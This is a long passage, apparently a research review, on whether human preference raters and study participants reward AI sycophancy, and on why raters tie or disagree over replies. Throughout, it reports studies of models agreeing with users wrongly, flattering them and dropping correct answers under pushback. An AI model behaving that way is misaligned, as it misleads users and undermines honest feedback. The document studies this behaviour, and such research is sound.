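Raters lean slightly towards the more agreeable reply. HH-RLHF has a bigger gap than Chatbot Arena mainly because its replies differ in agreeability more often. When replies do differ, raters in both datasets pick the more agreeable one 59% of the time, close to the upper limit of about 56% that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature. Their regression held the other features constant, while the gaps here are raw differences, so some of the lean may be a preference for something that tends to come with agreement, such as a fuller answer.

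In Community Alignment, raters chose the single most agreeable of the four replies 5.3% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean they avoided agreement, because many sets of four have no single most agreeable reply. If a fifth of the sets had one, raters choosing at random would pick it in 5% of all sets.

The gaps look different once the grader's verdict on the user's claim comes in:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
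| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF raters strongly prefer agreement when the user is right but barely prefer it when the user makes an invalid moral claim, which is roughly how a sensible rater would behave. Chatbot Arena raters do the opposite, and their largest gap in the table is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid. Community Alignment raters show little preference for agreement on any type of claim.

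Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only slices with more than 100 comparisons, and they give no margins of error for them. With 100 comparisons, half of them rated equal, the margin would be about 14 points either way. The +23.4 therefore probably reflects a real difference, but the true difference behind the −2.3 could easily be zero.

The researchers conclude that their data weaken the simple story in which human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. As a further check, they counted replies that agreed with the user when they should not have, and replies that challenged the user when they should not have:

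| Dataset | Only the chosen reply wrongly agrees | Only the rejected reply wrongly agrees | Only the chosen reply wrongly challenges | Only the rejected reply wrongly challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

They take the small differences between the first two columns as more evidence that the signal is weak. For HH-RLHF, this seems too generous to the raters. The differences are small largely because both replies usually have the same fault or neither does. In the pairs where only one reply wrongly agrees, HH-RLHF's raters chose that reply 58% of the time, so they favoured agreement about as much when it was a mistake as they did overall (59%). Raters chose the wrongly agreeing reply 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

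Unjustified challenges had a clearer effect. When only one reply in a Chatbot Arena pair challenged the user without good reason, voters rejected that reply 74% of the time, and raters in the other two datasets did so about 60% of the time. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of unjustified challenges.

Raters also often had to choose between two replies that both wrongly agreed with the user. Three models graded pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and the main grader flagged 42% of the replies for wrongful agreement. Paired replies seldom differed on this, so both must have been at fault in roughly a third of the pairs. The other two graders flagged 31% and 32% of replies, so the true share may be lower, but it is unlikely to be small.

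These results depend on the grader's accuracy. Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 of its errors, it marked wrongful agreement where most of the researchers had not. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the grading, the gaps stayed positive in all three datasets, at 7 to 10 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 for Community Alignment. But any two graders gave the same answer about which reply in a pair was more agreeable only 54% to 61% of the time (kappa 0.29 to 0.41). The overall gaps are therefore more reliable than the figures for particular kinds of claim.

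Even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right, a model trained on their choices may learn that agreement is good in itself if most users in the dataset are right.

### When people judge an assistant that takes their side

Experiments with users show a more consistent liking for agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant saw one reply, which either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

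Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, a difference of 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. They trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose reply took their side.

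Many participants do not seem to have noticed a loss of honesty. They often described the sycophantic assistant as objective, fair or honest. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people made such comments about as often when the assistant had approved of them as when it had disapproved. People who rated the sycophantic reply higher may therefore have thought it was both honest and kind.

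The non-sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment was also harsh. According to the preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants were presumably in the right and had good reason to mark down an assistant that condemned them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would call that reply a wrongful challenge. The two experiments with Reddit disputes avoid this problem if one accepts the forum's verdicts.

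Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply in their experiments, and they note that people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (May 2026). In their experiment, 500 US adults described a personal situation and then discussed it for three turns with each of three assistants. The sycophantic one affirmed their views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned their reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o, and participants saw them in random order, labelled only A, B and C.

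When participants were asked which of the three assistants they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The rest split fairly evenly between the other two (125 and 102 people, calculated from the published test statistic). People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but not significantly more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

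Two other experiments by the same team suggest how this could affect a rater choosing the more "helpful" reply. In one, 391 people rated the support they received from either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic assistant scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel valued. The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was 0.07, which could be due to chance. In the other, people talked to their assigned assistant 12 times over three weeks, and those with the sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful. It seems people can call an assistant more helpful because it supports them, without thinking it told them anything more useful.

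The researchers gave all three versions of the assistant the same instructions about tone, but a second step removed any validating or affirming language from the neutral replies. If that step also removed sentences such as "losing a job is hard", participants may have missed having their difficulties acknowledged rather than being agreed with. We would expect them to say "It understood me best" in either case.

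*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. The objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement and was reminded to stay respectful. The soft-sycophantic version supported the user but could raise gentle concerns, and the hard-sycophantic version agreed with the user even when that meant getting the facts wrong.

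The researchers first tested all four on benchmarks. They then randomly assigned 200 people to one version each, to discuss whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns below show how far each version's ratings exceeded those of the objective one, after statistical adjustment:

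| Version | Correct after repeated pushback | Replies that validate the user | Respect | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% | 50% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 78% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 94% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 94% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the objective version least and trusted it 0.52 points less than the default. All four versions scored 53% to 54% on neutral exam questions, so the objective version's advantage was that it stuck to a correct answer when a user pushed back.

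The bottom three rows fit less well with the idea that people want as much agreement as they can get. The hard-sycophantic version gave up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure, and participants rated it no better than the default. The default may already have agreed with people as much as they wanted, or some participants may have enjoyed the extra agreement while others found it suspicious. With about 50 people for each version, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

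Naveed and Fain say that their participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from factual questions, while the ratings come from conversations about policies on which reasonable people differ. An assistant that repeatedly criticises a user's opinion of the four-day week may be annoying without being more honest. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so the ratings can't show which change people disliked.

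In a second experiment, 198 people revised two emails using feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic version, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ measurably.

### Why the results differ

One plausible explanation is that people are more forgiving of agreement when the reply agrees with them. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, and they give invalid moral claims the largest reward. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF only played the part of a user. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues are a reason not to put too much weight on whether the conversation is the rater's own. The effect on perceived quality was 0.64 and 0.90 points when people imagined themselves in a stranger's dispute, and 0.46 when they discussed their own. The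 disputes and replies also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but imagining oneself in the user's place appears to be enough to produce the effect. A rater who reads the café question as an outsider might find it easier to choose B.

The gap also varied with how open to criticism the user sounded, which the grader in the Meta study recorded. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was 21.8 points when the user sounded defensive or had plainly made up their mind, and 13.4 when they invited feedback. For invalid claims from users who invited feedback, the gap was −3.5 in Chatbot Arena, +4.1 in Community Alignment and +6.7 in HH-RLHF. These three figures, all far below +23.4, are the closest match to the café case, because the user there asks what the assistant thinks. Chatbot Arena also had the largest share of users who were not open to criticism, which may explain some of its raters'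 preference for agreement.

Raters in these projects also answered different questions. Anthropic told its raters never to reward a falsehood, and the gap for invalid moral claims in HH-RLHF is 20 points smaller than in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters in the Arena pick whatever they personally prefer, while the raters for Community Alignment may have seen their task as a judgement about values. The user experiments mostly asked about quality, respect, satisfaction or the wish to keep talking. Cheng and colleagues did ask about honesty. Their measure of moral trust includes whether the assistant is truthful and genuine and has integrity, and the sycophantic assistant scored higher on it. Instructions had a large effect on the guides in the mushroom game, so they could plausibly produce differences of this size. None of these studies tested this by giving the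 same replies to raters under different instructions.

Higher stakes do not reliably make raters stricter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared messages by how much harm a wrong reply could do. From low to high stakes, the gap in favour of agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF, rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena, and barely changed in Community Alignment. High stakes may make a detached rater more careful and a worried user more eager for reassurance, which would fit the first two datasets, but this is a guess. The live experiments provide little evidence about serious decisions, since Cheng and colleagues chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, and the conversations about plastics also had little at stake for participants.

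The biggest gap in the evidence is that most of these designs have no reply like C. When raters choose between a warm reply that agrees and a cold one that doesn't, they may pick the first for its warmth rather than its agreement. Two experiments separated tone from agreement, with partly encouraging results.

The first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with Reddit disputes had 804 participants. The researchers used GPT-4o to write each reply in both a plain style and the style of a close friend, so some participants read a friendly message telling them that they were in the wrong. The friendly style had no significant effect on how people rated the quality of a reply, and it did not shrink the advantage in those ratings of taking the user's side. For moral trust, however, the usual reading of the regression is that taking the user's side added 0.61 points in the plain style but only about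 0.04 in the friendly style. The confidence interval for the difference between the two styles just reaches zero, so this result needs repeating.

The other experiment gives clearer support for warmth without agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant that was either complimentary or neutral in tone. The assistant either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept a balanced view throughout. Agreement made the neutral assistant seem more authentic and increased trust in it, but made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and reduced trust.

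Sun and Wang suggest that praise and agreement together make people suspect a motive, though either alone would seem sincere. This might also help explain why Naveed and Fain's openly sycophantic versions gained nothing over the default. But a balanced view of self-driving cars is much easier to accept than the news that your café would lose money every month. The complimentary assistant also praised people's thinking, which is different from acknowledging that they are having a hard time. An experiment closer to the café case would keep the correction the same and vary only whether the reply first acknowledged the layoff.

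## What ties and split votes say about conflicting values

Suppose five raters compare replies A and B in the café case, with "about the same" as a third option, and neither reply wins. The raters may think neither reply is better, each may find the choice hard, or some may firmly prefer A while others firmly prefer B. A developer would want to respond differently to each of these situations, but the votes can look alike.

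### Three ways to reach an even vote

Five raters might all answer "about the same" because they think both replies are too short to be useful and don't care which one wins.

Another five raters are torn between the replies. They give the same scores as Ines and Paul did, but put 45% of their weight on empathy, 25% on honesty and 30% on helpfulness, so both replies total 3.05. These raters care a lot about the differences between A and B, but they value A's warmth exactly as much as B's advantages. All five also answer "about the same".

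In the final example, two raters like Ines prefer A, two like Paul prefer B, and one is torn. The vote is 2–2, with one "about the same".

If raters have to pick a winner between two replies, the closest result five votes can give is 3–2. In the group with Ines and Paul, the torn rater decides the label, despite being the only one of the five without a preference. Five indifferent or torn raters would pick more or less at random, which produces a 3–2 vote 62.5% of the time, a 4–1 vote 31% of the time and a unanimous vote 6% of the time. Five people drawn from a large pool, half of whom vote like Ines and half like Paul, would produce the same pattern, so you can't tell firm disagreement from guessing by looking at vote counts, just as you can't with kappa. Recording who cast each vote helps to separate the two.

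An extra question can also separate the cases:

| Extra question | Indifferent | Torn | Opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How strongly do you prefer A (−3) or B (+3)? | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2, −2, 0, +2, +2 |
| How does each reply score on each quality? | Much the same | A ahead on empathy, B on honesty | A ahead on empathy, B on honesty |
| Why? | "Neither is any use" | "A is kinder, but B is right" | "They need encouragement" or "The plan loses money" |
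| Which would you pick now, and again next week? | Many switch | Many switch | At least four of the five repeat their choice |

Ratings of preference strength can identify the opposed raters, but only if you look at individual answers, because all three groups average 0. Separate scores for each quality distinguish the indifferent raters from the torn ones. They also show whether opposed raters see the replies differently or, like Ines and Paul, only give the qualities different weights.

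Raters' reasons can distinguish all three groups if raters know why they chose as they did and write it down. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made explanatory notes optional.

Having people rate the same replies again tests whether their choices are settled. If five people guess between two replies both times, there is only about a 3% chance that all five will repeat their first choice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues examined people who scored the same reply more than once in PRISM, a public dataset with scores out of 100. One person gave 63 and 85 to a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The researchers think this person was engaged but had no settled view on whether an AI should endorse political positions. They chose cases where the scores had changed, so these examples don't show how common unsettled views are.

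### What raters usually mean by a tie

Most recorded ties look more like indifference than inner conflict. In three public Chatbot Arena datasets totaling about 160,000 votes, users declared a tie 30% to 40% of the time. Rating systems like the Arena's treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found little support for this assumption. Ties were about as common between models with very different ratings as between models with similar ones, and ignoring ties when updating the ratings made them slightly better at predicting later votes.

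Draws depended more on the type of question. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, presumably because both models got the answer right. Raters picked a winner more often than usual on the most subjective queries. Questions that set kindness against candour are mostly subjective, so they probably produce few draws.

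Disagreement between users can easily go unnoticed in the Arena, though, because only the user who asked a question votes on the replies. If a thousand users asked about similar cafés, half might choose reply A and half reply B, with no ties.

When raters give different verdicts on the same pair, they don't always prefer opposite replies. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, human raters gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In most of the other mismatches, one rater called a tie and the other had a preference. Counting every mismatch as a clash of values would greatly exaggerate the conflict.

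### When confident raters disagree

Scoring qualities separately and then interviewing the raters shows firm disagreement more clearly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health on eight factors, each from 1 to 5.

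The most lenient psychiatrist's average score for empathy and validation was 1.24 points higher than the strictest one's. The gap was 1.69 points for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. In the interview, she or he said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply recommended professional help and didn't present itself as therapy. The third put empathy and practical next steps first, because a safe but cold reply might make someone leave the chat and not try again.

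Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds. The interviews support this, at least for boundaries. A new instruction could make the reminder required or optional, but the psychiatrists would probably still disagree about whether replies should include it.

The scores are weaker evidence that the psychiatrists would choose different replies. If one gives two replies a 5 and a 4 for empathy and another gives them a 4 and a 3, both prefer the same reply. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the researchers interpret as some raters scoring high where others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative, and a rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 barely ranks them. Jafari and colleagues could test whether the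 psychiatrists actually prefer different replies by having them choose between pairs, because differences in strictness would not affect those choices.

### The tied votes on ProSocialAlign

Banerjee and colleagues' method, ProSocialAlign, steers a model's replies towards a chosen mix of empathy, sensitivity, non-judgmental attitude, truthfulness and helpfulness. To test it, they drew 100 queries from ProsocialBench, their own set of harmful and sensitive questions. Five crowdworkers judged each query, choosing among three unlabelled replies: one from ProSocialAlign, one from a simpler variant of it, and one from a model given the desired mix only in its prompt. ProSocialAlign took 87% of the wins, the variant 10% and the prompted model 3%.

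Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters after correcting for chance, was 0.42. A kappa at this level can look discouraging even when raters usually agree. If individual votes divided in the same proportions as the wins, two raters would agree 77% of the time by chance, and this kappa would mean that they actually agreed about 87% of the time.

The researchers report that raters split evenly on some queries, mostly between ProSocialAlign and the variant. They say these ties often involved a conflict between empathy and truthfulness, or between sensitivity and helpfulness. That is plausible, but the published results can't confirm it.

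With five votes and three replies, the only possible tie for first place is 2–2–1. A win required at least three votes, so a tied query has no winner. Yet the three reported shares add up to 100%, with no share left for ties. The researchers may have broken ties by some other rule, replaced the tied queries, or reported shares of individual votes. They don't report how many ties there were. If the shares refer to votes, the prompted model received about 15 of the 500. Every 2–2–1 split includes at least one vote for it, so there were at most about 15 ties.

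The votes also don't show what the raters were weighing, because each rater made a single overall choice. To check the claim, Banerjee and colleagues would need to ask which of the tied replies was more empathetic and which was more truthful, then ask the same about replies to queries with a clear winner. If empathy and truthfulness conflict just as often for those queries, the conflict doesn't explain the ties.

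Some of the ties may reflect indifference. The variant uses the same kind of reward model as ProSocialAlign, so some of their replies were probably very similar. The researchers mention no option to call a tie, so raters who saw no difference would have had to guess. The 87% to 10% result shows that raters could usually tell the two apart, but the tied queries could be the exceptions.

The question raters answered is also a problem, because Banerjee and colleagues told them to select the reply that best fitted the stated attributes, which isn't necessarily the reply they would want. Two people with identical values could disagree about which reply sounds more sensitive. Paul could pick a gentle reply because the task called for empathy, even though he would rather hear the blunt version.

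### Choosing the weights instead of the reply

Banerjee and colleagues also asked people about the weights directly. For each question in their test sets, GPT-4o wrote three profiles, or preference vectors, each dividing 100% among the five attributes. Three raters from a group of five each chose the profile that seemed most appropriate. This time the guidelines encouraged them to imagine being the user. The researchers kept the profile chosen by the majority, discarded ties, and averaged the winning profiles within each category.

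These are the resulting weights for all seven ProsocialBench categories and three categories from other test sets:

| Category | Empathy | Sensitivity | Non-judgmental | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health and identity | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Self-harm and dangerous behaviour | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Violence and terrorism | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
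| Exploitation and sexual harm | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Harassment, discrimination and abuse | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Reproductive health and sensitive medical topics | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Misinformation and extremism | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Tailored financial advice | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Fake news and propaganda | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
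| Adult content | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In every category of every test set, truthfulness either has the largest weight or ties for it with a non-judgmental attitude, as it does for adult content.

The mental health weights are surprising because the guidelines suggested a different balance. Their worked example was a lonely user who sometimes thinks life has no meaning. According to the guidelines, many people would choose a profile with 30% empathy, 25% sensitivity and 20% truthfulness. The final average is much closer to an alternative in that example with 10% empathy and 40% truthfulness, so at first sight the raters seem to have ignored the suggestion.

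But the raters could only choose from what GPT-4o had written. If the three profiles for a question gave truthfulness 30%, 35% and 40%, the winner's figure had to fall in that range, even if every rater wanted 10%. If the raters had picked at random, the averages would reflect GPT-4o's usual weights. Comparing the winning profiles with the losing ones would show how much the raters' choices affected the averages, but Banerjee and colleagues don't report it.

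The rows also may not all be separate measurements. The HEx-PHI and HarmEval test sets share ten categories, and their weights are identical in all ten. Averages over different questions are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so the researchers may have rounded the weights heavily or used the same set for both tests.

Discarding ties removed the strongest disagreements. With three raters and three profiles, a tie means that each rater chose a different profile, which would happen 22% of the time if they picked at random. The researchers don't report how often it happened.

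Leaving out ties can make preferences look clearer than they are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared ways of handling ties between pairs of models in Chatbot Arena. For one of the more closely matched pairs, one model's lead was 0.133 without ties and 0.105 when each tie counted as half a vote for each side. Counting ties this way raised the number of judgments needed to detect the lead reliably from 186 to 300.

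The definitions affect the weights too. In the guidelines, truthfulness includes explaining why the assistant can't do something, and the sample sentence for it is a refusal. Many of the questions are harmful requests, including a sample in the paper about how to use panic disorder as a weapon against somebody. A large weight on truthfulness may therefore reflect a preference for clear refusals more than a view on how frank an assistant should be with a person in distress.

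The scheme splits a considerate manner into empathy, sensitivity and a non-judgmental attitude. For mental health, these three attributes add up to 52%, compared with 35% for truthfulness, and together they outweigh truthfulness in all seven ProsocialBench categories. If the scheme combined them into one attribute, the same profiles would seem to put a considerate manner first.

This affects the café case, which is closest to tailored financial advice. If we drop sensitivity and non-judgmental attitude and scale up the remaining weights, they become 14% for empathy, 50% for honesty and 36% for helpfulness, close to Paul's, and B beats A by 3.9 to 2.1. If we instead treat all three considerate attributes as empathy, B wins by only 3.3 to 2.95. We can't infer much from either result about what real users want from financial advice, because the category comes from collections of harmful requests.

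### Ten votes on each dilemma

A larger study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), collected ten votes on each of 2,262 dilemmas. In each dilemma, a user asks for advice on two possible actions, one that displays a trait (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness) and one that goes against it. The 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the preferable action or "about the same".

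Raters chose "about the same" only 7% of the time, and their other votes were split roughly evenly between actions that supported a trait and actions that opposed it. In Chatbot Arena, by comparison, 30% to 40% of votes are draws. The tasks differ a lot, because many Arena questions have a right answer that both models can find, while these dilemmas always offer two opposing actions. Still, the contrast suggests that people seldom call a tie when the options represent different priorities, so conflicts between values are more likely to appear as split votes.

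Indecision shared by the raters can explain only a small number of the even splits in this study. Even if the neutral votes had been concentrated on as few dilemmas as possible, they would have made up every vote on only about 160 of the 2,262 dilemmas.

It's hard to tell whether raters who took sides felt strongly. The instructions said that both actions might have distinct advantages and asked for the better one overall, which encourages torn raters to pick a side. A 5–5 split could consist of ten firm opinions or ten reluctant ones. Raters who chose the neutral option may have been indifferent or torn. The researchers counted each neutral vote as half a vote for each action, so ten neutral votes and a 5–5 split both come out as 50%.

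Raters favoured the empathetic action 42% of the time and the assertive one about 49% of the time. The empathy figure was the same in England and the United States, but it reached 47% among people aged 18 to 34. The 42% is an average, so it doesn't mean that 58% of people reject empathy. It would be the same if all ten raters favoured the empathetic action in 42% of the dilemmas and opposed it in the rest. The average also depends on the mix of dilemmas, because the researchers had a model write some with a clearly better option and others with no obvious answer.

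Empathy also means something different here. One statement behind the dilemmas is that people who are upset with somebody should try to see things from that person's point of view, whereas Reply A expresses empathy for the user. A rater who sympathises with an upset user might well advise against making allowances for the other person.

One of the published dilemmas is closer to a conflict between openness and kindness. A manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is, and asks whether to admit it. Both options have merit, but 90% of the raters favoured hiding the fear. Looking for value conflicts only among ties and split votes would miss this one.

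Taubenfeld and colleagues also gave the dilemmas to 25 language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They told the models to recommend exactly one action. Where people split about evenly, more than 91% of a model's repeated answers, on average, recommended the same action. When the researchers pooled one answer from each of ten models, the figure was still above 83%. On an evenly divided dilemma, then, a user who asks another of these models for a second opinion will probably get the same advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't claim that an assistant should reproduce the split among people.

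## Other reasons why raters disagree

Taubenfeld and colleagues designed their dilemmas to set one priority against another. Most comparisons in training data are not designed this way, but raters often disagree on them too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* sorts disagreement into three kinds. Raters may misunderstand the task or make mistakes, which calls for quality control. The instructions may be open to interpretation, which calls for clearer wording. Or raters may hold different views about what is right, in which case someone must decide how to take those views into account.

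Only the third kind of disagreement is a conflict of values. Asking raters to explain their choices doesn't always reveal which kind it is, because people's stated reasons often don't match how they decided.

### What split comparisons have in common

*Diverging Preferences* examined why raters disagreed in two public datasets made up mostly of real user requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. They picked the better reply or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. The 189 raters came through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 raters in the United States scored replies one at a time, covering about 12,000 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers used the individual scores.

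A pair of replies counted as diverging if raters preferred different replies and at least one rater's preference was significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Raters can disagree this often even if each one rarely departs from the majority. If four raters each pick the more popular reply nine times out of ten, they will split on about 34% of pairs.

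The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then separately labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their labels agreed moderately well (kappa 0.59 and 0.58).

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? (356 words or 53) | 38% | 44% |
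| Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a self-description or an imitation command prompt) | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | A maths answer that relies on the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained at two technical levels | 10% | 10% |
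| Four causes involving refusals | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet (a list or an objection) | 4% to 20% each | 0% to 4% each |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and format and unclear prompts are also among the most common. Refusals account for a much larger share in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The shares add up to more than 100% because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. With samples this small, the largest shares could be off by ten points or more.

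The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of it. This is plausible, but the labels record what the researchers thought had divided the raters. Two replies to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so someone looking for a cause of disagreement will often settle on length. Labelling a similar sample of pairs on which raters agreed would show whether large differences in length are more common when raters disagree.

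### Value conflicts that look like matters of style

None of the ten causes is a conflict between honesty and empathy. The simplest explanation is that few people asking about necklaces or hot pots need comforting or correcting. If so, such conflicts explain little of the disagreement in general-purpose data, though they could still explain most of it in conversations like the café one.

But the list could also hide disagreements about empathy and honesty. Acknowledging a layoff and softening a warning takes more words than saying that the rent is higher than the revenue. If raters split between a long, gentle reply and a short, blunt one, a researcher could reasonably attribute the split to length. But one rater might have chosen the short reply for its candour, and another because it was quicker to read.

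Raters' preferences for tact or directness seem to explain one published disagreement over refusals, though neither reason appears in the list of causes. A user asks why Latinos are privileged. One reply says that Latinos, like everybody, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologises and corrects the assumption in the question. A rater might prefer the first reply for its tact or the second for its directness.

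Disagreement caused by an unclear prompt can also be mistaken for a conflict between honesty and empathy. The café user asks what the assistant thinks, which could be a request for a business assessment or for some encouragement after a bad week. Two raters who read the message differently might choose different replies even if they would agree on the right reply to each reading.

An experiment could separate the effects of length and tone by writing the same advice in four versions: long and gentle, long and blunt, short and gentle, and short and blunt. The same researchers found that reward models usually learn a clear winner even from pairs that raters disagree on, so it matters whether raters are responding to length or tone.

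### One word, several standards

Unclear instructions can also make raters disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose three such raters compare replies A and B in the café case. The rater who looks for support picks A. The other two pick B, one because it is more informative and the other because it at least tells the user to drop the plan. The vote is 2–1, yet all three might agree if we asked them separately which reply is more informative, more supportive and easier to act on.

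Repeating the comparison wouldn't reveal the problem, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean supportive will keep choosing A and look like someone with a firm preference for kindness.

Psychologists use differential item functioning analysis to find questions that different groups read differently. It compares people from two groups who seem alike on the quality a set of questions is meant to measure, and checks whether they still answer one question differently. For instance, raters from two countries might agree about which replies are accurate, clear and kind, but one group might consistently give the kind replies lower scores for helpfulness. The groups would then probably be reading the word "helpful" differently, and interviews can show what each group took it to mean.

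Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to know why raters disagree. If raters hold different values, it may make sense to adapt replies to the individual user. If they only interpret a word differently, the developer should fix the question. The researchers suggest asking about narrower qualities, such as whether a reply is accurate or complete, or telling raters which quality takes priority.

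Raters who are given a definition can vote the same way and still disagree about which reply is better. If the instructions define "helpful" as informative, a rater who would otherwise pick A will pick B, but may still believe A is the better reply to send to someone who has just lost their job. How raters interpret "helpful" can also depend on their values, since people who care most about support are probably quicker to see it as help. It would be worth also asking raters which reply they would want the user to receive.

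### Three psychiatrists with the same rubric

Detailed definitions and training should reduce misreadings, and the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had both. The researchers invented messages about problems from ADHD to psychosis, with three levels of clinical severity and three of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them.

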